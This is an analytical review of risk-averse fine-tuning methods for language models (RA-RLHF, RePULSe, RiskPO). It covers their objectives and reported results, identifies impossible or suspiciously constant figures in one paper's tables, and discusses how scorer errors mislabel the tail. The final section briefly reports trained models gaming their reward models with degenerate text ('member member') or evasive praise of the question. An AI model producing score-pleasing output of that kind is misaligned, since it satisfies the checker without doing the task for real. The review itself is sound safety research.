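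In theory, however, the setting of $\alpha$ should make no difference. The policy with the highest mean $G$ has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the definition of $G$ gives $\tau \log Z(x)$ for every answer. For example, suppose the original model chooses equally often between answers that score 1 and 0, and $\tau = 1$. The best policy gives the better answer 73 percent of the time, and $G$ is 0.62 for both answers. With no spread in $G$, its CVaR equals its mean at every risk level. No other policy can do better, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and no policy has a higher mean. A model with enough capacity and training would therefore behave identically at every $\alpha$. Applying CVaR to $r$ alone, and subtracting the average penalty separately, would give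 the risk level a real role.

### Measured effects of the risk level

Any difference between settings must then come from limited capacity or incomplete training, and the published differences are large. Liu and colleagues tested on prompts that invite harmful answers, on film reviews that the model should finish positively, and on text that might turn toxic. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and averaged the worst ones. They don't report a plain average, so the worst 80 percent is the closest substitute. These are the results on two of the tasks for the 70-million-parameter model:

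| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF at $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-conditioned, set to the level tested | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

If the results are taken at face value, one adjustable model does at least as well as either fixed model. Caution lowers the score by 0.10 on the reviews, but on the safety task the more cautious RA-RLHF model is better on both measures.

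But these numbers can't all be right. The review score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. For RA-RLHF at $\alpha = 0.9$, the worst 60 percent of answers average 0.69 and the worst 80 percent average 0.89. The answers between the 60th and 80th percentiles would then have to average 1.49.

The results for a model 40 times larger are even harder to explain. The paper gives 84 scores at each size for the untrained model, the version with only a prompt and the five RA-RLHF models. Every score for the larger model is higher than the smaller model's by exactly 0.05 on the safety task, 0.01 on the reviews and 0.005 on toxicity. Separate training runs would not differ by a constant. The safety scores for a third model, with 8 billion parameters, are all 0.11 to 0.13 above those of the smallest. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in preparing the tables, but without one these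 scores are not usable evidence about the method.

### Sampling rare bad answers on purpose

Methods that learn from the model's own answers have fewer bad answers to learn from as the model improves. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025; not the group that developed APO) addresses this problem. An ordinary update directly lowers the probability $p$ of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer. In a simplified case with one good and one bad answer, the logarithm of $p$ falls at a rate proportional to $p$, so each halving of $p$ takes about twice as long as the one before.

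Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model, the sampler, to produce the first model's bad answers. The sampler's target is proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ with a negative $\beta$, which favours answers that score badly but that the main model could still plausibly give. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw answers from the sampler, score them, and move the sampler closer to its target.
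2. Weight these answers to correct for the remaining difference between the sampler and the target, and make them less likely under the main model.
3. Draw answers from the main model and apply an ordinary update to raise the mean reward.

If the sampler matches its target, steps 2 and 3 together follow the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}[r] + c\,|\beta|\, U_\beta$$

where $U_\beta$ is the exponential utility from earlier and $c$ is the weight on step 2. The previous difficulty with exponential utility was that the number of episodes needed grew in proportion to $1/p$, and a good sampler removes that cost. In the two-answer example, step 2 lowers the logarithm of $p$ at a nearly constant rate until $p$ is around $e^{-|\beta| d}$, where $d$ is the difference in score. With $\beta = -5$ and $d = 5$, this is about one in 70 billion.

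Like RePULSe, CeSoR creates bad episodes on purpose, but by changing the environment's random conditions. In language-model training only the model's own choices are random, so RePULSe has to learn which answers to sample. Zhao and colleagues first tried weighting the sampled bad answers by how far each scored above or below their average. This reinforced answers that were bad but not the worst, and the model soon learned to give them. The final version makes all the sampled bad answers less likely.

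### How far bad answers and average reward moved

In a toy test, a small model continued the words "This man is a" with two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Zhao and colleagues listed the offensive tokens and calculated their total probability exactly. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, while RePULSe reduced it much further with nearly the same average reward. The test had no penalty for diverging from the original model, so the policy with the highest average reward would also avoid offensive tokens.

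The larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and 20,000 prompts, some of them requests for harmful content. Answers counted as bad if they scored below −5 for the smaller model (on a scale of roughly −7 to 7) or below −7 for the larger (roughly −10 to 10). Bad answers were already rare, at very roughly 0.01 percent for the smaller model and 0.3 percent for the larger. Every method got the same number of sampled answers, so RePULSe's main model received half as many updates as the others.

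For a given average return, including the penalty, RePULSe produced fewer bad answers than ordinary training or training with extra punishment for low scores. On the smaller model, this held only at the lowest rates of bad answers. Stronger settings reduced bad answers further but lowered the average return. Zhao and colleagues report these changes in plots without giving the numbers, so it is hard to tell how much return was lost for a given reduction in bad answers.

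They point out that the penalty makes some loss of return unavoidable even after training has converged, and that the size of the loss depends on the penalty's weight. At $\tau = 2$, used for the larger model, the best policy makes an answer that scores 10 lower about 150 times less likely, relative to the original model. At $\tau = 0.2$, used for the smaller model, the factor is $e^{50}$. Nearly all of the smaller model's bad answers therefore probably came from incomplete training, and removing them needn't have reduced the return much.

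RePULSe's advantage also depends on the main model having little left to learn. With weaker penalties, training converges more slowly, and ordinary methods with their full number of updates did much better. The sampler starts as a copy of the main model, so if that model almost never gives a bad answer, the sampler has few bad answers to learn from. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be a bigger problem with better models.

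### Bundling questions in reasoning training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the standard method for training with a checker, samples several answers to each question. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RiskPO* that GRPO therefore neglects hard questions, and they propose an objective that gives more weight to low scores.

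Applying CVaR to single questions would run into the flat-tail problem, because the worst answers to a question all score 0. At $\alpha = 0.2$, training would get a signal only on questions that the model already answers correctly more than 80 percent of the time.

RiskPO instead adds up the scores on a bundle of five questions, for a total from 0 to 5. It samples several answers to each question and shuffles them so that each bundle contains one answer per question. The objective weights the worst fifth of bundles by $1+\omega$, the middle three-fifths by 1 and the best fifth by 0.

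RiskPO uses running estimates of the 0.2-quantile and the 0.8-quantile of the bundle scores, instead of a mean, as the baseline for the advantage. If the estimates are 2 and 3, and $\omega = 1$, bundles that score 0, 1 or 2 have advantages of −5, −3 and −1, and bundles with higher scores have an advantage of 0. All five answers in a bundle share its advantage.

Bundling gives the scores a tail, but it also removes the information about which questions are hard. Because the algorithm draws questions independently at random, each one in a bundle has the same overall chance of a correct answer, which is the model's mean accuracy. The total therefore follows a binomial distribution that depends only on that mean, so the objective also depends only on mean accuracy, whatever quantiles and weights it uses. For example, a model that always solves half the questions and never solves the other half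 has the same distribution of bundle scores as a model that solves every question half the time.

The update has the same limitation. If the model never solves a question, its answers still receive non-zero advantages, but these depend only on the other four questions in the bundle. On average, they don't favour any wrong answer over another, so they add noise but no signal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does more to emphasise hard questions. With 16 answers per question, it weights an improvement at 2 percent accuracy almost twice as heavily as the same improvement at 50 percent.

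### Benchmark gains without a tail objective

RiskPO still did well in tests. The table shows the percentage of questions that models with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly on the first attempt. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, and DAPO is an improved version of GRPO.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
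|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 13.3 | 13.3 | 28.3 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.4 |
| DAPO | 26.6 | 30.0 | 43.9 |
| RiskPO | 33.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |

RiskPO's lead over DAPO on the two AIME tests amounts to three questions out of 60, and this accounts for 60 percent of its lead in average score. On easier mathematics, code and geometry tasks, it led DAPO by 0 to 1 percentage points. Its lead over GRPO grew when the models had up to 16 attempts per question. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to solve new problems, though keeping its answers more varied would also help with repeated attempts.

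RiskPO's mean reward during training was almost the same as GRPO's. The model gave up no average accuracy to avoid bad outcomes, so these gains are not evidence of caution. Extra practice on hard problems is also an unconvincing explanation, because the objective doesn't distinguish them from easy ones. RiskPO's answers did stay more varied, and a version that favoured high-scoring bundles lost variety quickly and improved less. But both objectives depend only on mean accuracy, so the difference must come from how the algorithm carries out the updates, for example through their size, noise, clipping or adjustment for answer length.

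Accuracy varied with bundling on two easier mathematics benchmarks, averaging 65.8 percent without it, 68.3 percent with five questions per bundle and 66.7 percent with ten, compared with 66.6 percent for GRPO. An objective aimed at hard questions would have to estimate the accuracy on each question from several answers and then average over the questions with the lowest accuracy. Questions the model never answered correctly would still provide no signal.

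### Errors in the scorer

All these methods use a score to define the tail, so scoring errors can put the wrong answers in it. A checker can accept a correct final answer that follows from faulty reasoning. The problem is worse for harmful answers, because they are rare and false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose 1,000 of a million answers are harmful, and a reward model gives low scores to 95 percent of those and to 0.2 percent of the harmless ones. The low-scoring group then contains 950 harmful answers and 1,998 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the answers that training suppresses are harmless. The 50 harmful answers that the reward model missed are outside the tail, and training may even reinforce them.

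Some of the published outputs show that score and quality can differ. By the end of the toy test, the model that had learned not to swear typically completed the sentence with "member member". In their larger tests, Zhao and colleagues set low thresholds for bad answers because higher ones also caught nonsense and irrelevant text. The smaller model often answered harmful requests by praising the question and adding that it had no personal experiences. Answers were limited to 20 tokens, so the reward model never scored what might have come next.

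Using the same scorer for training and testing hides such problems. Zhao and colleagues did this in their larger tests, and Liu and colleagues did it in their main ones. Liu and colleagues also had a separate language model judge the answers. It rated the risk-conditioned model about equal to RA-RLHF models trained for each risk level, but the answers came from the same experiments as the doubtful tables.

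They suggest that people could rate several answers to each prompt and researchers could average the lowest ratings. This is practical for the worst fifth of answers, but collecting 50 answers from the worst 0.01 percent would take half a million ratings. A sampler like RePULSe's could find candidates with fewer ratings, but it favours answers that the reward model scores low, so it would miss harmful answers that the reward model scores highly.
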